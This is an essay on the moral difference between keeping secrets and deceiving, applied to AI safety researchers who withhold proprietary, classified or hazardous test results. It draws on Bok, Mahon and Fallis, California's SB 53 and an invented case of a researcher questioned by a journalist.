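# Keeping Secrets and Deceiving: The Moral Difference for Safety Researchers

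## What researchers keep from others, and how

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people misuse them, and how to prevent both. Some work at the companies that build the systems, others at government institutes or universities. They test a model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot) before release, look for ways around its safeguards, and write up the results. Much of what they learn never reaches the public. An employer may own it, a government may have classified it, or it could help an attacker.

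Withholding such information means knowingly not sharing it. Deception means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief, by words, acts or silence. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher James Edwin Mahon observes that most people think it is generally permissible to keep a secret and generally wrong to lie. Sissela Bok, who wrote books on both subjects, held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Withholding and deception are harder to tell apart in practice, because a researcher who never says anything false can still leave people believing something false, sometimes on purpose.

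### Three kinds of restricted information

Proprietary information belongs to a company. For a safety researcher, it usually means test results, training methods, and the abilities or even the existence of an unreleased model. The company restricts disclosure to protect its commercial position, using employment contracts backed by trade secret law. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret can be any type of scientific, technical or engineering information, written down or not. To qualify, the information must meet three requirements listed in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*: it must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Even facts an employee has memorized at work can qualify. Whether a failed safety test qualifies depends partly on whether a rival could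 profit from knowing about it.

Governments classify information when they judge that disclosure could damage national security. The state imposes the restriction, and the whole country is supposed to benefit. Some AI testing now happens under these rules. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. A month later, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold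 for "covered frontier models". Developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. A researcher could therefore know that a model meets the threshold but be unable to say what the threshold is.

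Hazardous information is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Examples are a prompt that reliably strips away a model's safeguards, or an unfixed flaw in widely used software. Often no outside authority restricts such information, and the researcher, her colleagues or a journal editor decides whether to withhold it. Withholding it protects possible victims, most of whom will never hear of the decision. Some institutions do exist for this purpose. An executive order, for example, creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

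One finding can belong to all three kinds. Suppose an evaluator in a classified test discovers how to make an unreleased model help with an attack. If the company waived its own claim to secrecy, the finding would still be classified, and declassifying it would not make the method any safer. Someone who hears "I can't discuss that" usually cannot tell which of these reasons applies, or whether the company just wants to avoid embarrassment. California has tried to make the reasons clearer when AI developers redact the safety documents they must publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted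 text for five years.

### From reticence to lying

Mahon places ways of speaking and staying silent on a scale, according to how much speakers reveal of what they believe. Candor, at the open end, means volunteering more than the conversation calls for. Non-acknowledgment is further along, and means that both people know something but neither mentions it. In an example Mahon takes from Thomas Nagel, a writer meets the author of a recent hostile review at a party. Both know about the review, but they talk, a bit stiffly, about real estate.

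Reticence is not mentioning what the listener has no reason to expect to be told. A passenger who chats with a stranger on a plane and does not mention her inoperable tumor is reticent. A secret is information deliberately withheld from someone. In Mahon's definitions, both the reticent speaker and the speaker keeping a secret believe something, believe that the listener does not believe it, and do not say it. The only difference is that someone keeping a secret thinks the information is relevant to the purposes of the conversation, while a reticent speaker thinks it is irrelevant. A secret can be false, and the attempt to keep it can fail. A researcher who withholds a failed test result is keeping a secret even if the listener has already heard about it from someone else, and even if the failure later turns out to be a bug in the scoring.

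Philosophers disagree about whether keeping a secret by deceiving someone is still merely keeping a secret. Someone may stay quiet about a weekend concert so that a colleague will think she spent the weekend working. Mahon says she is attempting to deceive, and that calling this "keeping a secret" under-describes it. Bok, however, defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information or evidence from reaching a person, which can be done by lying. The word "withholding" can be used whether or not deception is involved, but the meaning of "concealment" is disputed. Nagel uses it for reticence, secrecy and deception alike, while Mahon treats it as a form of deception.

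A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false but presents as sincere. Most definitions add an intention to deceive. Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner has lied, though he has not misled anyone about the hiding place. Thomas Carson rejects the condition about intent. His counterexample is a witness who testifies falsely out of fear of the defendant but does not want anyone to believe the testimony. Mahon discusses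 this case in *Lying and Deception* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson argues that all reasonable definitions still require an insincere statement.

Silence is not normally a lie, but it can be one when it has an agreed meaning. In the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was convicted of perjury.

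Deception is much broader than lying. A person can deceive without saying anything, as in Kant's example of packing a bag, as if for a journey, in order to catch a thief. A person can also mislead with the truth, which means saying only true things in order to produce a false belief. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but does not mention that she went on a date with Valentino last night. Misleading with the truth works by implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it because listeners assume the speaker is being cooperative. A half-truth misleads because of what it leaves out. A cover story is a false account that someone offers to hide the true one and to stop people looking for it. Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed, so if nobody acquires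 or keeps a false belief, the person has only tried to deceive.

A duty to inform is an obligation, from a role, promise or law, to tell someone a certain kind of thing. Carson says a tax adviser deceives her client if she knows of a legitimate exemption and does not mention it. Mahon is not sure that the duty by itself shows that she intends to deceive.

### Not knowing and being mistaken

Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is lacks a true belief, while someone who thinks it is Riga rather than Tallinn holds a false one. A person who knows that she doesn't know can look the answer up, ask around, or put off a decision that depends on it. A person who is sure it is Riga sees no reason to check, so she will book a flight to the wrong city.

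In a 1977 paper, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished two kinds of deception. It is positive when the victim gains or keeps a false belief, and negative when the victim loses a true belief or never gets it. On their view, hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone does not learn of a distant earthquake is negative deception. Augustine and Aquinas did not use the word "deception" that way, and Aquinas thought it lawful to hide the truth prudently by keeping it back. Mahon agrees with them, and Carson's definition also requires a false belief. Even Chisholm and Feehan ranked failing to add to someone's true beliefs as the least bad of the types they listed.

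Keeping information from people can also lead them to form false beliefs. A newspaper reader who has never heard of a particular safety test has no belief about its result. But if she believes that companies announce serious failures and she hears of none, she may conclude that there were none. If there was one, she is now mistaken, although nobody has told her anything. Many philosophers treat deception as intentional, and on their view she was deceived only if somebody meant her to draw that conclusion.

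### One case and six responses

An invented case puts these distinctions side by side. A researcher at an AI company knows that an unreleased model has failed a serious safety test. Her contract forbids her to disclose the result. A journalist, who knows nothing about the failure, asks her whether testing has turned up anything serious. She might respond in any of six ways:

1. "I don't discuss unreleased models." She says this every time anyone asks, whatever the news.
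2. She declines to comment, but she does so only when the news is bad. When tests go well, she says so.
3. She points the journalist to a public report that lists the tests the model passed and omits the one it failed.
4. "The model we released passed every test." This is true. It concerns a different model.
5. "Testing was delayed by a hardware fault." There was no fault; she has invented it.
6. "No."

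Until the journalist asked, the researcher's silence was arguably reticence, since nobody had raised the subject. The question makes the failure relevant, so on Mahon's definition the researcher is now keeping a secret even by politely refusing to answer. If any of the six works, the failure stays out of the next day's paper.

Only the hardware fault and the flat "No" are statements the researcher believes to be false. The hardware fault is a cover story, which gives the journalist something to write down. The public report and the remark about the released model contain nothing untrue. The two refusals could use exactly the same words. They differ in what the researcher says on other days, which the journalist may not have noticed.

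### Who is asking

Others besides the journalist might ask the question, and the researcher may owe each person something different. Mahon's airline passenger is merely reticent when she does not tell a stranger about her tumor, but she may be keeping a secret if she does not tell her son.

A regulator can be legally entitled to information that the public is not, as under California's Senate Bill 53. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Summaries of its assessments of the risk from using models inside the company go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An amendment removed these from the public disclosure requirements, according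 to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A state office could therefore learn about trouble with an unreleased model well before any newspaper does. The failed test would not by itself count as a "critical safety incident", which companies must report within 15 days. Most of the law's definition requires actual harm, and the part about models that deceive their developers excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit.

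The law also protects employees who report dangers to certain colleagues and authorities. If an employee responsible for managing these risks has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, they may tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a coworker with the power to investigate, and the company may not retaliate. Journalists are not on the list. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements to anyone about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

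Other claims on the researcher don't come from the law. A colleague who is about to connect the failed model to more of the company's systems needs the result to do the job safely. A research participant, such as a volunteer in a study of how persuasive a chatbot is, agreed to take part based on what the researcher said, and is the person she is experimenting on.

A hostile government is the most extreme case. Kant imagined a thief who grabs a victim by the throat and demands to know where the money is. Kant said that a victim who answers "I have no money" does not lie, because the thief has no right to demand the truth. The legal philosopher Charles Fried thought that a false answer to the thief can still be a lie. Whether or not it is, a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal a model looks more like the thief than like the regulator.

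The researcher can seldom choose a single audience, however. Two people who know that the FBI is tapping their phone can say something false to mislead the agents. On the traditional definition, they deceive the agents without lying to them, because they are addressing each other. A researcher speaking to a newspaper can't separate the people she addresses from the people she deceives in this way. She may mean her invented hardware fault for a foreign intelligence service, but the regulator, her colleagues and the paper's other readers will see it too, and most will have no reason to doubt it.

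## Why lies need a justification and secrets may not

A safety researcher could keep a failed test out of the newspaper by politely declining to discuss it or by inventing a hardware fault, and most people would think better of the refusal. The best-known account of why comes from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978) and *Secrets: On the Ethics of Concealment and Revelation* (1982). Bok holds that there is a presumption against lying, which only a strong enough reason can overcome. She sees no such presumption against keeping a secret, though doing so may still turn out to be wrong.

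Bok defines secrecy broadly, as the intentional blocking of information or evidence. A voter who folds her ballot and an official who shreds a report are both keeping secrets in this sense. Every deceiver has to keep the truth secret, but many people who keep secrets don't want to deceive anyone. Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy*, an essay on the book, says Bok treats secrecy as neutral, good or bad depending on its purpose. Because secrecy includes both secret ballots and cover-ups, a presumption against it would be odd.

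### What a lie does to the listener

Bok looks at lies from the listener's position. Suppose an engineer is about to connect a model to more of her company's systems and asks whether it passed its safety test. A colleague falsely says yes, so she connects it. Although she made the decision, her colleague's lie determined it. Lee's *Bok* quotes a passage in which Bok calls deceit and violence the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings and observes that both can make people act against their will. Lee's *Perspective of the Deceived* also quotes her reason for being wary even of small lies, which is that listeners can't tell which lies are trivial, so it makes sense for them to distrust all lies.

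Bok's other argument concerns trust. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, reconstructs it by imagining a world in which people do not generally tell the truth. Nobody there could rely on anything she heard or read. She would have to check even the simplest facts herself, and she could hardly get the education to do so, because pupils have to take most of what they read in textbooks on trust. Everyone therefore benefits from a general practice of truth-telling, including liars, whose lies work only on people who expect the truth. A liar wants everyone else to keep telling the truth while she makes an exception for herself. Unless she can justify the exception, she is a free rider, even if nobody ever finds out about the lie.

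Bok also feared the damage that lies do when people discover them. In *Lying*, she wrote that when trust in people's truthfulness "shatters or wears away, institutions collapse." That is plausible for lying on a large scale, but a single lie rarely does measurable damage, so the objection to ordinary lies has to rest mostly on the argument about free riding.

Neither argument applies easily to secrets. When the researcher declines to answer, she gives the journalist no claim about the test to rely on, so she does not exploit anyone's trust in her word. The journalist may still make a worse decision without the information, a point Bok's critics have developed.

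### What people need secrets for

Bok also had positive reasons for protecting secrecy. Lee quotes the passage where she ties control over secrecy to four elements of human autonomy: identity, plans, action and property. Someone who is losing her faith may need to think about it for a year before her family knows. A union may need to keep a strike plan secret until the strike begins, and a scientist may want to test an idea before others hear of it. People keep their burglar alarm codes secret to protect their property. Without any control over secrecy and openness, Bok thought, human beings "could not remain either sane or free."

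Her claim is about control, which includes choosing when to reveal something. An employer that forbids a researcher to ever mention a result takes away some of the researcher's control, even though the employer is enforcing secrecy.

In *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a 1983 review of *Secrets*, King adds that Bok traced the ability to keep secrets to childhood, where it develops together with a sense of being separate from other people. But Bok also saw harm in secrecy. People who hide nearly everything start to suspect others of doing the same, and those others may become secretive in response. "Secrecy both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice," she wrote, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes. Secret practices protect some people's liberty while reducing others', and they tend to spread. So she did not presume in favor of secrecy either, and judged secrets by their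 circumstances.

### Secrecy joined to power

Power mattered to Bok more than most other circumstances. By King's account, she tended to defend personal secrets but leaned toward disclosure in public life, especially in politics. When an organization works in secret, outsiders cannot examine or criticize its work. Its members easily come to overestimate their own importance, and their judgment suffers. Bok accepted that states and armies will always have some secrets, but she asked for constant public discussion of which types of information they may keep secret. For instance, a government could hide the location of its submarines, but it would have to publicly defend the rule that permits this.

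In the interview *Sissela Bok*, Bok told the journalist Bill Moyers that societies need shared moral limits on secrecy, as well as on violence, deceit and betrayal. Without limits on secrecy, she said, the other three could go on without anyone knowing.

In the lecture *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life* (2006), Bok gave an example in which hardly anyone had to lie. Woodrow Wilson campaigned for president in 1912 on the view that secrecy means impropriety, but by 1918 his government was imprisoning critics of the war and pressing newspapers to censor themselves. When the influenza pandemic arrived, Wilson barely acknowledged it in public, though as far as Bok could tell he never told an outright lie about it. The papers repeated official assurances that people who washed their hands and took other sensible precautions had nothing to fear. Bok thought free criticism of the government might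 have saved thousands of lives. Nobody can verify that, but a government that had silenced its critics could plausibly leave citizens without guidance.

Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, worries about governments and businesses that use claims of privacy as cover for secrecy. Dentith argues that a private person can ask others not to pursue a personal matter, but that it is less clear whether anyone is entitled to a secret, or whether outsiders do wrong by prying into one. Bok also distinguished privacy from secrecy, and she thought that an official could forfeit the protection of privacy by lying. Boris Yeltsin had a severe heart attack between the two rounds of Russia's 1996 presidential election, but his circle said he had a cold, and voters saw videos of him dancing. Bok argued that, whatever claim he had to medical privacy, public officials who lie to citizens about a private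 matter make it a public one.

Bok worried about secrecy in science for similar reasons. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described open communication as one of the defining norms of science and called secrecy its antithesis. Many scientists and policy-makers agreed, although commercial and military secrets were already part of scientific work. Vermeir and Margócsy (2012), in *States of Secrecy*, credit Bok with pointing out, by 1982, how far the ritual denunciations of secrecy were from the practice. She granted that science has some practical need for secrecy, but she feared that new secretive practices would become so entrenched that they changed the momentum, quality and direction of research in ways that would be hard to reverse. She called on scientists to take responsibility for preventing this. Vermeir and Margócsy cite a survey in which 50 percent of scientists felt safe discussing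 their ongoing work with others in 1966, and only 26 percent in 1998. The drop fits her prediction that secrecy would spread, but we can't tell from it whether the research got worse.

Bok also put respect for the individual before freedom of inquiry. King reports that she rejected social science experiments on unwitting subjects as unethical. Her example was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks.

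### How to judge a lie

Bok did not think lying is always wrong. She proposed a procedure for testing a lie that seems necessary for some good purpose, and she summarized the procedure in three steps.

The first step in justifying a lie is to look for a way to achieve the same aim without deceiving anyone. Many lies can't be justified because such a way exists. The researcher who invents a hardware fault wants to keep the failed test out of the paper. "I don't discuss unreleased models" would do that just as well if she said it every time, so she doesn't need the lie, even if her reasons for secrecy are good.

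If no honest alternative will work, the person considering the lie sets out the moral reasons for and against it, including her relationship with the listener and the good and harm the lie would do. Bok thinks the most serious mistake at this stage is to weigh the good and harm of one lie as if it were an isolated event, because people then leave out three "hidden risks". The first is to the liar, who overestimates her chances of escaping detection and, if she does escape, may find the next lie easier. The second is to her colleagues and profession. A journalist who catches one evaluator lying about a test has reason to doubt the next evaluator, who may be telling the truth. The third and most remote is to trust in general, since people who suspect lies start to imitate them or retaliate.

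The last step is the publicity test, in which the would-be liar asks how a public of reasonable people would respond to her arguments. According to Fullinwider, Bok wanted this check because people planning to lie find good reasons too easily, while people who have been lied to rarely concede that the lie was justified. Bok's example is a headhunter who was proud of her method for getting candid references. She made up rumors about a candidate, for example that he took credit for other people's work, and watched how the referee reacted. She had never imagined someone telling her own boss such a story while he was deciding whether to promote her.

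Bok advised consulting friends and colleagues, and then "persons of all allegiances". The wider audience matters in a case like Oliver North's, where the liar's admirers would have approved of what he did. North, a White House aide, admitted deceiving Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret dealings over arms for Iran, and many Americans treated him as a hero. When Moyers asked her about this, Bok said enough Americans did not care whether North lied to Iranians or to members of Congress. They put themselves in the place of the liar instead of the people he lied to.

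This test is hard to apply because consulting the public about a lie beforehand almost always gives the lie away. Fullinwider admits that the procedure is usually impractical and that people often have to imagine what others would say instead. Someone who has already convinced herself that a lie is justified will probably imagine that the public agrees with her. The test is more useful for policies than for single lies. A police force can publicly defend its use of undercover officers without naming any of them, and the public can respond.

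### Mahon's four positions

Mahon thinks that Bok and most other moral philosophers judge secrets too leniently. His argument depends on two ways an act can be generally wrong. If lying is *prima facie* wrong, in his usage, a strong enough reason cancels the wrongness, so a lie that saves an innocent person's life is not wrong. If lying is *pro tanto* wrong, the same reason only outweighs the wrongness, and the liar has still done something wrong, even though she chose the lesser of two wrongs. Mahon does not choose between these accounts, and "generally" in the table covers both.

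| Position | Lying | Keeping a secret | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAULT | Generally wrong | Generally permissible | Bok, W. D. Ross, many consequentialists and virtue ethicists |
| STRICT | Always wrong | Generally permissible | Kant, and with some qualification Augustine and Aquinas |
| HARSH | Generally wrong | Generally wrong, but less so than lying | Mahon defends it as the right way to state the common view |
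| VERY STRICT | Always wrong | Generally wrong | Mahon leaves it open for debate |

Philosophers with very different theories arrive at DEFAULT. An act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its results, can seldom work out all the results in advance, so she needs rules of thumb. Lying usually has worse results than telling the truth, and keeping secrets usually has better results than telling everybody everything, so she adopts one rule against lies and another in favor of secrets. STRICT forbids every lie, even to a murderer at the door, but treats secrets as DEFAULT does. Under HARSH, secrets need a justification too, and they differ from lies only in degree.

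Mahon uses his scale to show that secrets belong there. The full scale runs from candor through non-acknowledgment, informativeness, reticence, secrecy and deception to lying. He takes the dividing lines from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people normally follow certain maxims in conversation. Two of them, about quantity, are to say as much as the exchange requires and to say no more than that. Informative and reticent speakers obey both. A candid speaker breaks the second, like a customer who tells a bookshop clerk that a character in the novel she is buying is based on a friend.

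Mahon finds none of these acts wrong in itself. When one does harm, as when someone candidly tells terrorists where a school is, the harm is what makes it wrong. Non-acknowledgment does break the rule about saying enough, but both people already have the information. Someone keeping a secret breaks the same rule with a listener she believes lacks the information.

Mahon's definition of a secret is narrower than Bok's. Under Bok's, a man who intentionally keeps his neighbor from learning that he was once a Cub Scout has a secret, whatever the two of them are talking about. Mahon would call that reticence unless the subject had become relevant. He also objects that for Bok, keeping a secret must actually prevent someone from learning the information, while under his definition the listener may already have heard it.

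Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. Bok does not presume that secrecy needs a justification, but she counts a lot of harmless reticence as secrecy. Mahon does presume that a justification is needed, but only for a much smaller category that excludes this reticence. They also disagree about cases. If a journalist asks about a test and the researcher says nothing about a result she knows is relevant, Mahon thinks she needs a reason. Bok might not think so, at least if no one involved has power over others.

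### The argument from equality

Mahon's argument for a presumption against secrets starts with two friends at a conference in New York who are discussing where to go on their free afternoon. One knows that a gallery the other would enjoy has just opened, but doesn't mention it. Her friend misses something good, but that loss cannot be the whole wrong. If she had overheard strangers having the same conversation and kept quiet, they would have lost as much, and it is not clear that she would have wronged them.

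Mahon argues that the wrong lies in how she treats her friend. She believes the information is relevant to their conversation, and if their positions were reversed, she would rationally want her friend to tell her. There is no relevant difference between them, since both have limited knowledge and depend on others for what they don't know. By keeping quiet, she treats her friend as less deserving of the information than herself, only because her friend is someone else. Mahon adapts this from Kant's argument against lying, although Kant defended keeping secrets.

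Nobody would object to plenty of the secrets people keep. People plan surprise parties, expectant parents keep the sex of their baby to themselves, journals hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other, and voters cast secret ballots. Mahon agrees that none of these seems wrong, but he points out that each has a justification. The party is meant to benefit the person kept in ignorance, and anonymous review benefits everyone involved. In his view, a secret needs such a justification to be acceptable, even if the vast majority of secrets have one.

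The weak point in the argument is the idea of what a speaker would rationally want. A voter who keeps her choice to herself is usually happy for her neighbor to do the same. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement may fully accept that a researcher at another company, under a similar agreement, would refuse to answer *her*. Neither claims a privilege that she denies to others, so the charge of inequality no longer seems to apply. Mahon could answer that the fairness of the arrangement is the justification he was asking for, and perhaps it is. But then his argument applies to secrets that the keeper would resent if someone kept them from her, and it is less obvious that every secret starts out wrong. The gallery is a good example for him because it is hard to think of any reason for not mentioning it.

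### Is making people ignorant as bad as deceiving them?

The philosopher Don Fallis goes further than Mahon. In his chapter *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?*, "making someone ignorant" includes keeping her ignorant. Deception is one way of making someone ignorant. His example is James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, who answered "No sir" when Congress asked whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Anyone who believed him was ignorant of the surveillance because she believed it did not exist. A person can also be ignorant because she has suspended judgment on a question, or because she has never thought of it, which philosophers call deep ignorance.

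Fallis claims that withholding information may be as objectionable as deception, though he doesn't count all withholding as deception, because he reserves that word for causing false beliefs. As Mahon reports the argument, someone who deliberately keeps a woman ignorant manipulates what she believes, and through that what she does, just as a deceiver would. She also ends up knowing less than she might have. An abstract of the same argument, titled *Introduction* (2016), mentions unfaithful spouses who hide the evidence of their affairs. The other spouse may have no false belief about any particular evening, but she still arranges her life in a way she might change if she knew.

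Mahon objects by returning to his airline passenger. Suppose she tells neither the stranger in the next seat nor her own children about her tumor, and intends all of them to remain ignorant. If intending their ignorance made withholding wrong, keeping the tumor from the stranger would be as wrong as keeping it from her children. Mahon thinks it is not, so something else must make it wrong to keep the tumor from her children.

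Fallis partly answers this by distinguishing intending not to mention something from intending that the other person not know it. A passenger who says nothing because the subject wouldn't interest the stranger may not care whether he finds out. If a hospital letter fell out of her bag and he read it, none of her plans would have failed. But other passengers would very much want the stranger not to know, and would quickly push the letter back into the bag. Most of us would judge that even they do nothing wrong, so Mahon's objection holds for them. This suggests that the wrongness of withholding depends on what the listener has some claim to know.

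In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) proposes that you keep someone in the dark about a fact if and only if you intentionally cause her not to have a true belief about it. He thinks that earlier writers, including Bok and Mahon, focused too much on the means, such as withholding, and too little on the result. His first examples are passwords and credit card numbers that we want to keep from hackers. The definition works well enough, but it would need a good deal added to serve as a moral guide, since we don't owe hackers our passwords.

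Fallis has a stronger argument about the consequences of ignorance. Ignorance is easier to correct than a false belief only when the person knows that there is something to find out. Dentith points out that people can know that someone is keeping a secret without knowing its content, and can sometimes work out roughly what it is. A journalist who hears "I can't discuss that" is in this position, and she can try another source. Someone who has never heard of a test, or of the danger it was meant to detect, has nothing to look for. She is hardly better off than if a company had told her that no such danger existed, except that nobody has used her trust against her.

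### Who has to give the reason

The choice between DEFAULT and HARSH may seem to matter little in practice. Mahon himself says that HARSH need not be very harsh, because a very weak justification might be enough for a secret. We reach the same verdict on surprise parties and secret ballots from either starting point. The same is true of the gallery case, since a follower of Bok could condemn that silence for the harm it does to the friend.

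DEFAULT and HARSH lead to different outcomes when no one can give a reason for or against keeping a secret. Suppose an AI company has never published the results of a certain kind of test, nobody there remembers why, and an outsider asks for them. Under DEFAULT, the company may keep the results secret until someone shows that doing so is wrong. Under HARSH, it must justify the secrecy or release them. The outsider would struggle to make her case, because she would have to explain whom the secrecy harms without knowing the results. It is more sensible to ask the company for a justification, since it has the information, and one can think so without accepting Mahon's argument about equality.

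Whether keeping secrets is *pro tanto* wrong can also matter after a secret comes out. If it is, a company that rightly kept a flaw secret for three months while engineers repaired it might still owe its customers an explanation. If the secret needed no justification in the first place, the company has less to explain.

On powerful institutions, Bok ends up close to Mahon, though for different reasons. Her four grounds for secrecy concern human autonomy and only partly apply to organizations. A company can have good reasons to keep its plans, activities and property confidential, but it has no inner life or sanity for secrecy to protect. Its secrets can also affect large numbers of people who had no say in them. And the managers who decide what to withhold are often the ones whom disclosure would embarrass, so they judge their own case much as a liar does. King complained that Bok should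 have said more about the differences between personal and political secrecy, which may be two distinct things that share a name. That criticism supports putting the burden of proof on institutions even if individuals remain free of it.

An institution can meet that burden without giving up the secret. It can publish its rule for withholding a type of information and the reason for the rule, as California requires developers to do in general terms when they redact their safety documents. Even a government that voters have authorized to classify information owes them this much, because they can only sensibly renew or withdraw that permission if they know roughly how the government uses it. Giving a reason can still reveal too much. An attacker who reads "We are withholding this because it would help an attacker" learns that there is something worth finding. A standing rule, announced before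 anyone has discovered anything, reveals less than an explanation for withholding a particular finding.

Little of this burden falls on the individual researcher. If she keeps quiet about a half-tested idea of her own, Bok would not ask her to justify her silence. When she declines to discuss the failed safety test, she is following her employer's restriction and may not know all the reasons for it. The journalist can reasonably ask the company what its rule is and why it has one.

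## When silence deceives

A journalist who asks a company about a safety test and gets no answer may still form a belief about the result. Her belief may be false, and the company may have been counting on that. Few people would call the company's silence a lie, but Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, argues that deceptive omissions can be just as common, misleading and dangerous as lies. He also thinks silence can sometimes be a lie, if people can take it as a communication. The juror who did not raise his hand is an example, because the questions gave his silence an agreed meaning. Most silences have no agreed meaning, so listeners can misinterpret them.

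### Acts and omissions

In their 1977 paper, Chisholm and Feehan also distinguished between causing the victim's false belief or ignorance by doing something (commission) and merely allowing it (omission). Combined with four possible effects on the victim, this distinction gives eight kinds of deception. Most of the examples in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Effect on the other person | By commission | By omission |
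|---|---|---|
| She gains a false belief | Tell her something false | Let her read that your chief executive resigned for health reasons, when you know the company forced him out for mismanaging funds |
| She keeps a false belief | Forge a document that settles her doubts | Let a child go on believing in Santa Claus |
| She loses a true belief | Distract a forgetful person so that she forgets something for good | Let something else distract her |
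| She never gains a true belief | Hide the part of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Don't mention the earthquake |

The chief executive's case seems like deception, at least if the person who keeps quiet wants readers to believe the official story, but it is much harder to see how someone deceives a friend by not mentioning an earthquake.

Augustine distinguished hiding the truth from lying. Everyone who lies wants to hide some truth, he wrote, but people mostly hide truths by keeping quiet. His example was Jesus, who told the disciples that he had many things to say to them that they could not yet bear. He told them nothing false, and they learned that he was withholding something. Aquinas and Mahon also do not count this kind of withholding as deception, because it leaves people ignorant rather than mistaken.

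In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels side with Chisholm and Feehan, saying that deception can weaken a true belief or keep one from forming. They also argue that people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs, so a false belief can be part of a harm as well as a cause of it. That argument seems to fit Mahon's narrower definition better. Someone who has never heard of the earthquake has no false belief about it, so her desire not to have false beliefs has not been frustrated.

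Mahon's side has the better case. If failing to supply a true belief were deception, we would all be deceiving nearly everyone nearly all the time, and calling something deception would no longer be a reason to object to it. But his argument only covers listeners who end up with no belief. Mahon accepts that people can deceive by remaining silent. On his definition, a deceiver intentionally brings about evidence that leads someone to a false belief, and silence can be evidence. For example, people reasonably take a quiet smoke alarm as a sign that there is no fire, so someone who secretly removed its battery could deceive the household without saying anything.

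### What the listener expects to hear

In a passage that Mahon quotes, Carson writes that withholding information can be deception if there is a "clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it. The tax adviser in his example meets this condition because her client expects her to mention every exemption that applies. When she mentions none, the client concludes that there are none. A neighbor who knew about an exemption could say nothing without leading the client to that conclusion.

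People usually expect to be told what others are obliged to tell them, but silence can give them a false belief only if they have that expectation. If a law requires companies to tell customers about a certain kind of fault, a customer who has never heard of the law will draw no conclusion from a company's silence. A company that breaks the law has failed in its duty to her but hasn't deceived her. Another person may expect AI companies to announce every failed test, although no law or promise requires it. She will draw a false conclusion when a company stays silent about a failure, and whether the company has done anything wrong depends partly on whether it encouraged her expectation. Carson's word "clear" helps because a company can't be responsible for every odd assumption about it. Courts that apply California's unfair competition law use a similar test. They treat a failure to disclose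 as deceptive only if the public had some expectation or assumption about the matter, and the claim fails if the company had no duty to disclose.

Carson separately defines keeping someone in the dark. One person does this to another by actively and intentionally preventing her from learning something. He can also do it by failing to tell her something when he knows she wants the information and could easily give it, or when people in his role are expected to provide it. Mahon objects that the part about roles describes what Carson elsewhere calls deception. The tax adviser's silence would both keep her client in the dark and deceive the client.

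The overlap is less of a problem if we ask what the client ends up believing. If she has read about the exemption and her emails asking whether it applies to her go unanswered, she knows that she doesn't have the answer, but if she assumes that her adviser has already claimed everything she is entitled to, she has a false belief. Even then, the adviser may have kept quiet out of laziness, without caring what her client believed. That would be a serious professional failure, but not deception on the usual view that deception is intentional.

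### Working out what silence means

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. The answer depends on how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, compared with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. For a test that may have gone badly, and a company that has said nothing about it, the rule is:

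P(bad | silence) = P(silence | bad) × P(bad) ÷ [P(silence | bad) × P(bad) + P(silence | good) × P(good)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the result was bad, given that the company is silent.

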